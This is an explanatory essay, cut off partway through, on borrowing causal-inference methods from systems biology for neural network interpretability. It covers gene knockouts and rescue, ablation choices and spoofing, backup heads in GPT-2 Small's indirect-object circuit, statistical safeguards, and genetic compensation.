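# Causal inference methods from systems biology in neural network interpretability

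## Cells and neural networks as systems to be explained by intervention

Systems biology studies how the thousands of interacting molecules in a cell together produce the cell's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the numerical operations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Evolution shaped the cell and an automated training procedure set the numbers in the network, so nobody designed the inner workings of either. Researchers in both fields therefore start with a working system and have to find out what its parts do. Their main tool is the intervention, in which an experimenter disables or alters one part and measures what changes elsewhere. Biologists have intervened on genes for decades and have developed methods for designing such experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Interpretability researchers now run similar experiments on language models.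 Some took their methods from biology, and others arrived at them independently.

### Genes and the networks that regulate them

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a molecule, usually a protein. Proteins do most of the chemical work in a cell, from breaking down food to copying DNA. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription, and then uses the RNA copy to assemble the protein. A gene's expression is the amount of product the cell is making from it, which biologists usually measure by counting RNA copies.

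Cells express different genes in different conditions. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes its machinery for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce. Proteins called transcription factors control this by responding to particular conditions and raising or lowering the transcription of particular genes. *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors, which regulate about 4,500 genes, according to *Book Review* (Wentworth, 2019), an essay on Uri Alon's systems biology textbook. Transcription factors often regulate the genes for other transcription factors, which allows a kind of logic. If factors X and Y can each block gene Z, then Z is active only while both are absent.

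A gene regulatory network is a directed graph in which an arrow from one gene to another means that the first raises or lowers the activity of the second. Biologists mostly cannot determine these arrows from the DNA, so they perturb the cell and infer them from the changes in gene expression. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* (2025) presents a method for doing this with large single-cell datasets. The scale of the task makes it difficult, since there are about 20,000 possible single-gene perturbations and, as *MechPert* (2026) notes, a typical experiment covers only a fraction of them.

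### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual description of their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The residual stream is the running total, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. It is the only channel through which one layer can affect a later one.

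Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part has several heads that move information between token positions. A head assigns a weight to each token up to and including the current one, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of it to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. An experimenter can therefore remove one head without affecting the others in that layer, although later layers will receive a different input. The MLP part processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function.

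Engineers specify a network's heads and neurons, but these need not be the parts that carry distinct meanings. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attributed such cases to superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. Each is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a sparse autoencoder feature.

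Rewriting activations in terms of features loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which GPT-4, run on activations reconstructed from a dictionary of 16 million units, predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. These features are therefore estimates of the network's parts. In what follows, heads, neurons, layers and features all count as components because an experimenter can intervene on any of them.

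### Why correlation between parts is not enough

Both a cell and a language model can contain a system with three parts, A, B and C. In a cell, A is a gene for a transcription factor that raises the expression of genes B and C, and B's product may also act on C. In a language model, A is an attention head in an early layer, B is a head in a later layer that reads what A added to the residual stream, and C is the logit of some next token. A's output also stays in the stream, so it can reach C without going through B.

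A researcher who only observes B and C rising and falling together cannot tell whether B drives C or A drives both. In the second case, A is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither acts on the other. Recording B and C for longer will not settle the question, since both explanations predict the correlation. The experimenter can settle it with an intervention, by setting B to a chosen value regardless of A's value and observing C. If C changes, B is a cause of C.

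Both fields still rely heavily on correlations because they are easy to collect. Biologists group genes with highly correlated expression into modules and guess that the members share a function. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies this "guilt-by-association" logic to the components of a network, grouping those that respond in the same way to changes in the data. Such groups are good sources of hypotheses, but they don't show which genes or components affect which others.

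Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene expression in single cells, has some heads whose attention patterns resemble known links between transcription factors and their targets. This resemblance is not evidence that the model uses those heads to predict the effects of perturbing a gene. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked all 324 heads by the resemblance and flattened the attention patterns of the highest-ranked ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.704 at predicting the effects of perturbations with the top five heads flattened and 0.703 with the top ten flattened. Neither intervention made a difference. The heads may still contribute to the predictions, since other parts of the model may do the same job, and the study itself suggests that the relevant computation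 is spread redundantly through the model.

Neuroscientists encountered a form of this problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object, so information can be present in one part of a system without the rest of the system using it.

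### Total, direct and indirect effects

Interventions also raise the question of which routes an effect takes. If, in the example, B equals 2A and C equals A + 3B, then raising A by one unit raises B by two and C by 1 + 6 = 7. This is the total effect of A on C, the change by all routes together. If the experimenter instead raises A by one unit while holding B at its old value, C rises by only 1, which is the direct effect. The remaining 6 units are the indirect effect, and B, which carries them, is a mediator.

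An effect is "direct" only relative to the parts researchers have measured. If an unknown gene D lies between A and C, A's effect through D counts as part of its direct effect on C. Similarly, in neural networks, researchers who study attention heads commonly call an effect direct if it passes through no other head, even though it may pass through MLP layers.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses this vocabulary to organise the field of causal interpretability. It treats the network's computation as a causal graph from input to output, with every component as a possible mediator. To measure a component's indirect effect, a researcher runs the model normally, runs it again on the same input with the component set to another value, and subtracts one output from the other. The intervention is called ablation if the new value is zero or an average,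 and activation patching if it is the component's activation on a different input. The paper traces the approach's popularity to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who used it to score individual neurons and attention heads.

The arithmetic above worked out neatly because every influence in it was additive. Suppose instead that C appears only when A and B are both present, and that B is present only when A is. Switching A on switches C on, so the total effect is 1. But switching A on while holding B off does nothing, and neither does forcing B on while A is off. Both separate effects are zero and the whole of the total effect lies in the combination. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the general rule as

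total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction,

where "pure" means that the other route stays at its baseline value. They argue that transformers are especially prone to interactions, because the residual stream provides a route around every component, and later nonlinear steps then mix what came through the component with what went around it.

An experimenter can patch a component's normal activation into a run on an altered input, which measures the pure indirect effect. Patching the altered activation into a normal run instead measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. On a standard task in GPT-2 Small, the two methods' rankings of attention heads by importance had a rank correlation of only 0.51.

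Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An experiment may show that C depends on B, and measure the effect well, without showing what B computes. To identify B's role, a researcher has to state what operation B performs and derive predictions that do not follow from rival accounts.

### A worked example: indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example of a circuit comes from the same task on which Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disagreement. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". The right answer is "Bob", the indirect object.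 A simple rule for getting this answer is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

The readout is the logit difference, here the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name. Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

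Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output and identified 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "Alice", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which depend on previous token heads, supply the same information by another path. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Alice) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they turn the attention of the name mover heads away from "Alice". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The chain from an S-inhibition head through a name mover head to the logit difference is a real example of A, B and C.

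Later experiments return again and again to the heads at the end of the chain, which fall into these groups:

- The primary name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. When Wang and colleagues tested what these heads write for a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head.
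- The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- The backup name movers are eight heads that mostly take on the copying role once the primary ones are gone.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking that they had not missed any copies of the name movers. They ablated all three primary name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output, and found the ones that had taken over. For each ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name belongs in that place but removes the information about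 which name occurs twice. The small drop does not depend on that choice. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11 per cent.

The map has known gaps. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads keep 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and see whether the two still agree. They did for most sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. The map also dates from 2022, and GPT-2 Small is much smaller than current models. Researchers still use the circuit because so much is known about it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language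 model, partly because its discoverers worked by hand and removed whole groups of heads, which few later studies have done.

### Who drew the comparison with biology, and why

Wentworth's 2019 essay opens with an electrical engineer who refuses to analyse a circuit produced by simulated evolution because nobody designed it to be understandable. Wentworth had once thought the same about organisms and deep neural networks. Alon's book changed his mind by showing that cells reuse a small set of wiring patterns and that only a few designs can do certain jobs reliably. He wanted reassurance from biology that people can understand the inside of an undesigned system. The evidence from cells is a fair answer to the claim that such understanding is impossible in principle, though it involves no measurement of any neural network.

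In 2020, interpretability researchers did not agree on what they were studying or how to judge results. Olah and colleagues wanted a standard of evidence, and in *Zoom In* they proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. They described the work as a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning" and acknowledged that this assumes different networks have similar circuits. If each network had its own unrelated set, the study of circuits would be much narrower, just as there would be little point in a general science of cells if every species had cells with entirely different organelles.

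The next year, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) gave a longer list of parallels. One likens a neural network to a transcription network, since both are graphs of excitation and inhibition. Another likens a neuron with several unrelated functions to a gene with several unrelated effects, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Olah labelled the text a rough note, asked readers to take it "with a big grain of salt", and observed that many classic methods for finding wiring patterns assume sparse graphs, whereas neural networks are not sparse by default. The correspondences also change within the note. A gene corresponds to a neuron in one place and to a feature in another, and the model is variously compared to an organism, a brain and an ecosystem. This does no harm in a list of ideas, but anyone who wants to transfer an experiment has to choose one correspondence.

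Concern about AI safety led the philosophers Kästner and Crook to compare AI research with the life sciences. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that most methods for explaining AI cannot predict what a system will do in a new situation because they explain only one decision at a time. Their example is CLIP, an image model that would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this weakness, but researchers could easily explain it once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words. Kästner and Crook recommend the discovery strategies of the life sciences, in which researchers break a behaviour down into sub-functions, locate each in some part of the system, and test the result by systematically manipulating the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*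 (2025) also supports treating a mechanism, in both biology and AI, as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. But Kästner and Crook explicitly claim a likeness only between research strategies, not between individual methods. Their argument therefore does not show whether a particular genetic experiment would support the same conclusion if performed on a model.

Some researchers have since borrowed from biology at that level. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026), which studies a transformer trained on DNA, borrows the term epistasis from genetics for the effect of removing two components together minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The table pairs the main biological methods with their nearest counterparts in models.

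| Method in cells | Counterpart in models | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout: complete removal of a gene's function | Ablation or activation patching of one component | Does the behaviour depend on this part? |
| Knockdown: partial reduction of a gene's activity | Scaling a component's output down by degrees | How does the effect vary with the dose? |
| Double knockout, to measure epistasis | Ablating two components together | Does the effect of one loss depend on the other? |
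| Perturbation screen | Ablating many components in turn, with the same readout each time | Which parts matter, out of thousands? |
| Perturb-seq: a screen that records each perturbed cell's gene expression | Recording activations throughout the model after each ablation | What else changes inside? |
| Inference of a gene regulatory network | Tracing which components act directly on which | Where do the arrows run? |
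| Search for wiring motifs and co-expression modules | Search for recurring circuit patterns and for components that respond alike | Is there structure above the single part? |
| Trials on gene networks with known wiring | Trials on models with a built-in mechanism | Does the method recover the right answer? |

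## Removing one part at a time

### The yeast deletion collection

In a gene knockout, an experimenter deletes one gene and compares the altered cells with normal ones. Between 1998 and 2002 a consortium of laboratories did this for almost every gene in baker's yeast, as *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) describes. In each strain, the consortium replaced one gene with a gene for antibiotic resistance, then used the antibiotic to kill any cells that lacked the replacement. Each strain also received a barcode, a short DNA sequence that identifies it. Researchers can therefore grow thousands of strains in one flask and count the barcodes afterwards. If a strain has become rarer, its missing gene mattered for growth in that flask.

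A strain that lacks an essential gene dies before anyone can study it. The consortium therefore began with yeast cells that had two copies of every gene and deleted only one copy of the gene being studied. As *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* explains, the cells then formed spores, which inherit a single copy of each gene, and a gene counted as essential if the spores without it could not grow. By this test, 18.7 per cent of 5,916 genes were essential in a rich medium containing glucose. Of the surviving strains, 15 per cent grew slowly.

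These shares depend on the medium. A rich medium supplies amino acids, for example, so a cell needs the genes for making them only in a medium that lacks them. When biologists grew the strains under more than a thousand chemical and environmental stresses, 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth under at least one. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, pooled 14,495 published screens and found that virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, although the median gene had one in only 0.6 per cent of them. "Nonessential" therefore means only that cells survived without the gene in the conditions tested.

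A knockout shows what Hu and colleagues call a gene's causal relevance in a particular strain and condition, but not its causal role. Turco and colleagues found that strains unable to make the amino acid tryptophan were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, including an antipsychotic drug and two pesticides. They suggest that the chemicals interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan, which a normal cell can survive because it makes its own. The sensitivity doesn't show that the tryptophan genes detoxify all these chemicals.

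Giaever and Nislow report that the deletion strains also showed little relation between which genes increase their expression under a stress and which genes the cell needs to survive it. Biologists had assumed from the correlation between stress and expression that the cell needed those genes.

The consortium also checked each deletion, using several DNA tests per strain to confirm that the replacement was in the right place and the original gene was gone. About 1 per cent of the first transformed cells had an extra copy of the supposedly deleted gene, and about 6.5 per cent had an unrelated harmful mutation. The consortium discarded these strains, but some problems surfaced only later. One laboratory found that 96 strains from a single plate all had the same additional mutation in a DNA repair gene. Deleting a gene can also disturb its neighbours, because yeast genes lie close together.

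### What to put in a component's place

An experimenter can remove the wrong part of a neural network, even though networks don't acquire stray mutations during an experiment. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer into one vector, then uses a matrix to mix them into a single update to the residual stream. To remove a head, the experimenter has to zero its section of the vector before the mixing. Zeroing a section of the same size afterwards would remove part of every head's contribution.

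Huang (2026) found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. In the test, GPT-2 Small read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods was only 0.057. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

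Even an experimenter who targets the right head has to decide what to put in its place. When a gene is gone, the cell simply contains none of its product. A component's output is a list of numbers that later layers use in their calculations, and those calculations need some numbers there. Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, and let M(x, a) be the model's prediction on x when the experimenter sets that output to a. The main choices for a are:

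- Zero ablation: a = 0. This assumes that zero is a neutral output, as if the component had nothing to add.
- Mean ablation: a = E[A(X)], the component's average output over a chosen set of inputs. This assumes that the average is neutral and that the inputs are a suitable comparison.
- Resample ablation: a = A(X′), where X′ is another input drawn at random. This is activation patching with a random source. It assumes that a genuine output from an unrelated input can stand in for missing information.
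- Optimal ablation: a = a\*, the constant that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))], where L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. This assumes that the least harmful constant is the best substitute for absence.

Suppose an attention head outputs 7 when a sentence is in the past tense and 5 when it is in the present, and the two tenses are equally common. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, a value that later layers never received in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 6, which carries no information about tense but is also a value no real sentence produces. Resample ablation replaces it with 5 or 7, which are both ordinary values, but half the time the value is wrong for the sentence's tense. Optimal ablation uses whichever constant harms the model's performance least, which need not be near 6.

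*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero ablation and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. In the example, the average is 6 and the deviation is plus or minus 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A large effect under zero ablation may therefore come from losing the constant 6, which has nothing to do with tense. The paper treats such an effect only as evidence that completely removing the head deprives the model of something it needs.

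The choice of replacement value matters much less when researchers remove weights instead of activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with their overall mean did almost the same damage as replacing them with zero, because the mean was tiny compared with the weights.

### False information from the replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input, and spoofing inserts false information. In the tense example, resample ablation can make the model process a past-tense sentence as if it were in the present tense. A replacement can also conflict with information from the rest of the model, producing a combination that never occurred in training. An experimenter measuring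 the component's contribution should count only the damage from deletion.

Optimal ablation limits the damage from spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the smallest possible loss. Like zero, mean and resample ablation, it uses a value that is independent of the current input, so all four methods delete all the information the component carried about that input. A random replacement cannot achieve a lower loss than the optimal constant, because its loss is an average of the losses from individual values, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any further loss under the other three methods must therefore come from spoofing.

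Li and Janson measured this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, using attention heads and MLP layers. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names and so introduces fewer contradictions.

| Method | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
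|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

So for the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation, and two-thirds under mean ablation, came from the replacement value. Mean and resample ablation, at least, distorted the ranking of components less than the estimates of how important each one was. Optimal ablation also measures deletion imperfectly. Even the best constant may distort the model's computation a little, and the search can choose a value that the component never produces. On a task where one answer is much more common than the others, the constant might even supply that answer.

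Spoofing can reverse a conclusion about what a component contains. Some vision models have register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that zeroing the registers of the model DINOv3 cut its accuracy at finding corresponding points in two images from 78.9 to 57.8 per cent. But the model kept its performance when the registers received average activations, random noise or shuffled registers instead, so it needed plausible values there but hardly depended on which ones. The zeroing result alone would have wrongly suggested that the registers hold important information about each image. Putting average values in the token that summarises the image, however, cut classification accuracy to 0.1 per cent, as zeros did. Mean replacement can therefore reveal dependence on content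 where it exists.

### Necessity, sufficiency and rescue

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back. A part can meet one condition without meeting the other. If two heads supply the same information and the behaviour needs only one of them, neither is necessary, but each is sufficient, because restoring either one after removing both brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both heads, each is necessary but not sufficient, because restoring only one after removing both does not bring the behaviour back. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that a head's importance in such cases depends on which other heads are present.

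Some neurons are necessary for a model to work at all. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for small sets of neurons whose removal would ruin the model. Setting three neurons to zero in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Removing three neurons also ruined a model with 72 billion parameters, and in other large models it destroyed abilities as different as arithmetic and factual recall. These neurons are necessary in the way that a gene for part of the protein-making machinery is necessary for almost everything a cell does, but the result does not show that they store facts or do arithmetic. Setting the activations to zero may also have caused some of the collapse through spoofing.

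Geneticists test sufficiency with a rescue experiment. They put a working copy of the gene back into the deletion strain and check whether the cells recover. If they do, the defect came from the missing gene rather than a stray mutation elsewhere. The copy can come from another species. Giaever and Nislow note that many human disease genes can replace their yeast counterparts, which is good evidence that the two proteins can do the same job. Rescue shows sufficiency only in a limited sense, because the rest of the cell is still working.

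Interpretability researchers often go further and ablate everything outside a proposed circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that circuits tested this way preserved 33 per cent of the model's predictions when everything outside them was replaced with zeros, but only 3 per cent when it was replaced with activations from other inputs. Zero ablation exaggerates the importance of a single component, but here it made the circuits look more sufficient. This happened because some components outside a circuit lower the score of the model's answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 Small. Zeroing them can raise that score above its level in the intact model.

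### A rescue at one position

*Structure is not mechanism*, the study of DNA models that borrowed the term epistasis, contains a closer counterpart of the geneticist's rescue. The experiment used GENERator, a model that predicts the next piece of a DNA sequence, and targeted one row of weights in an MLP layer. This row determines one of the numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream at every position. The experimenters chose it during a census of rows with unusually large activations in 22 models. They removed or restored the row's contribution at selected positions and measured the loss on 100 stretches of human DNA.

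| Row's contribution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6.385 |
| Deleted at every position | 8.754 |
| Deleted only at the first position | 8.722 |
| Deleted everywhere except the first position | 6.386 |
| Deleted everywhere, then restored at the first position | 6.386 |
| Deleted everywhere, then restored at a matched later position | 8.754 |

GENERator reads DNA in six-letter blocks, and deleting the row cut the probability it gave to the correct next block about elevenfold on average. Its loss rose above 8.318, the loss of a model that gives equal probability to all 4,096 possible blocks.

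The size of the rescue is

rescue fraction = (loss after deletion − loss after restoration) / (loss after deletion − intact loss).

The recovery here is (8.754 − 6.386) / (8.754 − 6.385), or 0.9996, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.998 to 1.002. In the control, shown in the last line of the table, restoring the same row at another position recovered nothing, so the recovery depended on the position and not merely on restoring a row.

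*Structure is not mechanism* lists preservation and restoration at the first position as separate conditions, but in this model they are the same calculation. Removing a row's output cannot affect the earlier steps that produced it, so restoring it gives the same contribution as never removing it. In a cell, restoring a gene differs from never deleting it, because the cell may have changed while it lacked the gene.

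The first position holds the same start marker in every sequence, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The row's contribution there is therefore the same for every sequence and carries no information about the DNA. Mean ablation at that position would replace the contribution with itself and have no effect. Zero ablation removes this constant and shows that the model cannot work without it.

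A second measurement illustrates why the effect of losing a part may not reveal what the part does. After the deletion, the proportion of the letters G and C in the DNA that the model generated fell from about 0.420 to 0.307, and restoring the first position brought it back to about 0.412. But the proportion fell in the same way when the experimenters replaced the row with a random one that did equal damage. The drop seems to accompany any severe damage at this location, so it does not show that the row controls the proportion of G and C. These results concern one row in one model, and the study does not claim that similar rows elsewhere work in the same way.

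### Deciding which effects are real

An experimenter who removes thousands of parts in turn will see some large effects by chance. In human cells, biologists usually disable genes with CRISPR, in which a short guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell often repairs the cut badly, which disables the gene. Some guides fail, and others cut a similar sequence elsewhere. Biologists therefore design several guides for each gene and trust an effect more when different guides produce it. They also include non-targeting guides, which match nothing in the genome, to see how much the readout varies when no gene is disabled. Cutting DNA harms a cell whichever gene it hits, so some screens add guides that cut only where disrupting the sequence is harmless. These guides control for damage done by the procedure itself, which is the same kind of problem as spoofing.

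Biologists also repeat their screens, because results vary. Turco and colleagues compared eight screens for genes that yeast cells need to respire. On average, 71 per cent of the genes that one screen identified appeared in at least five of the eight. Agreement was poorer across a wider range of experiments. Of 164 pairs of screens that measured nearly the same thing, only 30 per cent gave closely similar results gene by gene.

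The last safeguard is a correction for the number of tests. If a biologist tests 5,000 genes that have no effect and accepts every result with a p-value below 0.05, about 250 will pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The experimenter chooses a tolerable rate, q, and ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest. They then find the highest rank k whose p-value is no greater than (k/m) × q, and accept the results at ranks 1 to k. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and q set at 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

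*Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* reports a screen of 3,509 deletion strains in another species, fission yeast. The screen used the same correction and also required a difference of at least 5 per cent in colony size. By these criteria, 732 strains grew more slowly than normal in rich medium and 760 in minimal medium. The minimum difference matters because a precise enough experiment can detect differences too small to be of interest.

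A famous 2009 neuroscience experiment by Bennett and colleagues showed the risk of not correcting for multiple comparisons. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and uncorrected tests detected apparent activity in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that experiment.

Some interpretability studies now use most of these safeguards. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models questions such as whether a Chinese or a white American presenter should give a talk on feng shui, with "either" as a third option. They measured how much more readily a model picked a person rather than "either" when one of the two belonged to the culture in question. They used attention patterns to select two or three heads per model, then blocked those heads' attention from the relevant identity to the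 cultural item. This weakened the preference by 9.0 to 23.5 per cent in all eight models.

For comparison, Floro and Benedetto drew the same number of random heads from the same layers, 100 times in each of four models. None of the 400 draws had as large an effect as the chosen heads, and the average change was close to zero. Blocking attention from the unrelated identity slightly strengthened the preference in those four models. The other four were the base versions of the same models, before training to follow instructions, and served as a test of heads chosen elsewhere. Floro and Benedetto applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across models. The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the chosen heads matter more than arbitrary ones, but it is a fairly easy test, because blocking attention to the cultural item has little effect on a head that attends to it only weakly. Heads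 that attend to the item as strongly as the chosen ones would have made a harder test.

Huang used the corrected method to choose five heads on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, far more than removing random heads or other heads from the same layers. As a further control, Huang tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task. The evidence that they did was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). GPT-2 Small evidently relies on these heads, but the experiment gives little evidence that they are specific to copying.

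Accuracy did not work as a readout for the arithmetic task, because GPT-2 Small got every sum wrong even when intact and no ablation could lower its score. Huang had to measure the probability of the correct answer instead. Repetition also works differently in models. When Huang reran the whole analysis, the results matched byte for byte, so an exact repeat checks the code but does not test how far a finding generalises. Researchers need new prompts or another model for that. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that single estimates of a circuit can be unstable and create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

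Many papers still leave out some of these precautions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. By their standard, none contained a test that could have proved those assumptions wrong, although three examined how sensitive their results were. Two more coders found no such section in any of 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention one. The standard is also strict, since Wang and colleagues' search for sets of heads whose removal would break their own circuit doesn't count under it. Still, the gap has practical consequences. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites two studies that proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network.

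Lin and Liu did not count random controls or corrections for multiple testing, so it is harder to say how often papers omit them. Even careful studies can lack one of them. *Structure is not mechanism* compared its chosen rows with random rows and with the largest other rows in the same layer, but did not correct for its many statistical tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for circuit research among the things statisticians could still develop. Checking whether results depend on the replacement value is easier, since it only requires rerunning the experiment with a different value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, much as a biologist would try a second guide against the same gene.

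## Compensation and dose

A gene knockout can look harmless either because the cell does not need the gene in the conditions tested or because the rest of the cell compensates for its loss. A biologist who overlooks compensation will dismiss a gene that matters. Interpretability researchers run the same risk with components such as the primary name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, because backup heads largely compensate for their loss.

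### How cells make up for a lost gene

The simplest safeguard against losing a gene is a duplicate. An ancestor of the zebrafish doubled its whole genome, so many of the fish's genes still come in pairs, and losing one of a pair may do little. But a duplicate doesn't always protect the fish. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes zebrafish that lack the muscle gene smyd1b and develop muscle disease even though they have a close duplicate, smyd1a. The fish don't raise smyd1a expression in response, but forcing them to make more of it relieves the disease. This suggests that smyd1a can compensate for the loss, but that the fish normally make too little of its product to do so.

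A cell can also compensate for a lost enzyme by making the enzyme's product through other reactions or taking it up from its surroundings, as yeast does with tryptophan. Fast-growing organisms such as yeast can acquire further mutations that restore their growth.

Lastly, a cell can change the expression of its remaining genes, which geneticists call genetic compensation. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of it after a knockout to yeast in 1969. Losing one copy of a gene can be enough to trigger it. Mice with one working copy of Nipbl should have half the normal amount of its RNA, but the amount falls by only 25 to 30 per cent (*The good, the bad, and the ugly*), which suggests that the remaining copy is expressed more than usual.

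### When a knockout and a knockdown disagree

Zebrafish researchers often found that partially knocking down a gene did more harm than knocking it out completely, though a complete knockout should do at least as much. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) investigated this with egfl7, a gene involved in building blood vessels. They deleted four DNA letters from it, which left a truncated protein that cells barely produced. Fewer than 5 per cent of the mutant fish had brain haemorrhages, and the mutants otherwise looked normal and grew into fertile adults.

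The knockdown used a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds a gene's RNA and stops the cell from translating it into protein. Injecting one nanogram into normal embryos reduced Egfl7 protein by about 80 per cent and caused severe blood vessel defects. CRISPR interference, which blocks transcription without cutting the DNA, lowered the gene's RNA by about 60 per cent and also damaged the vessels.

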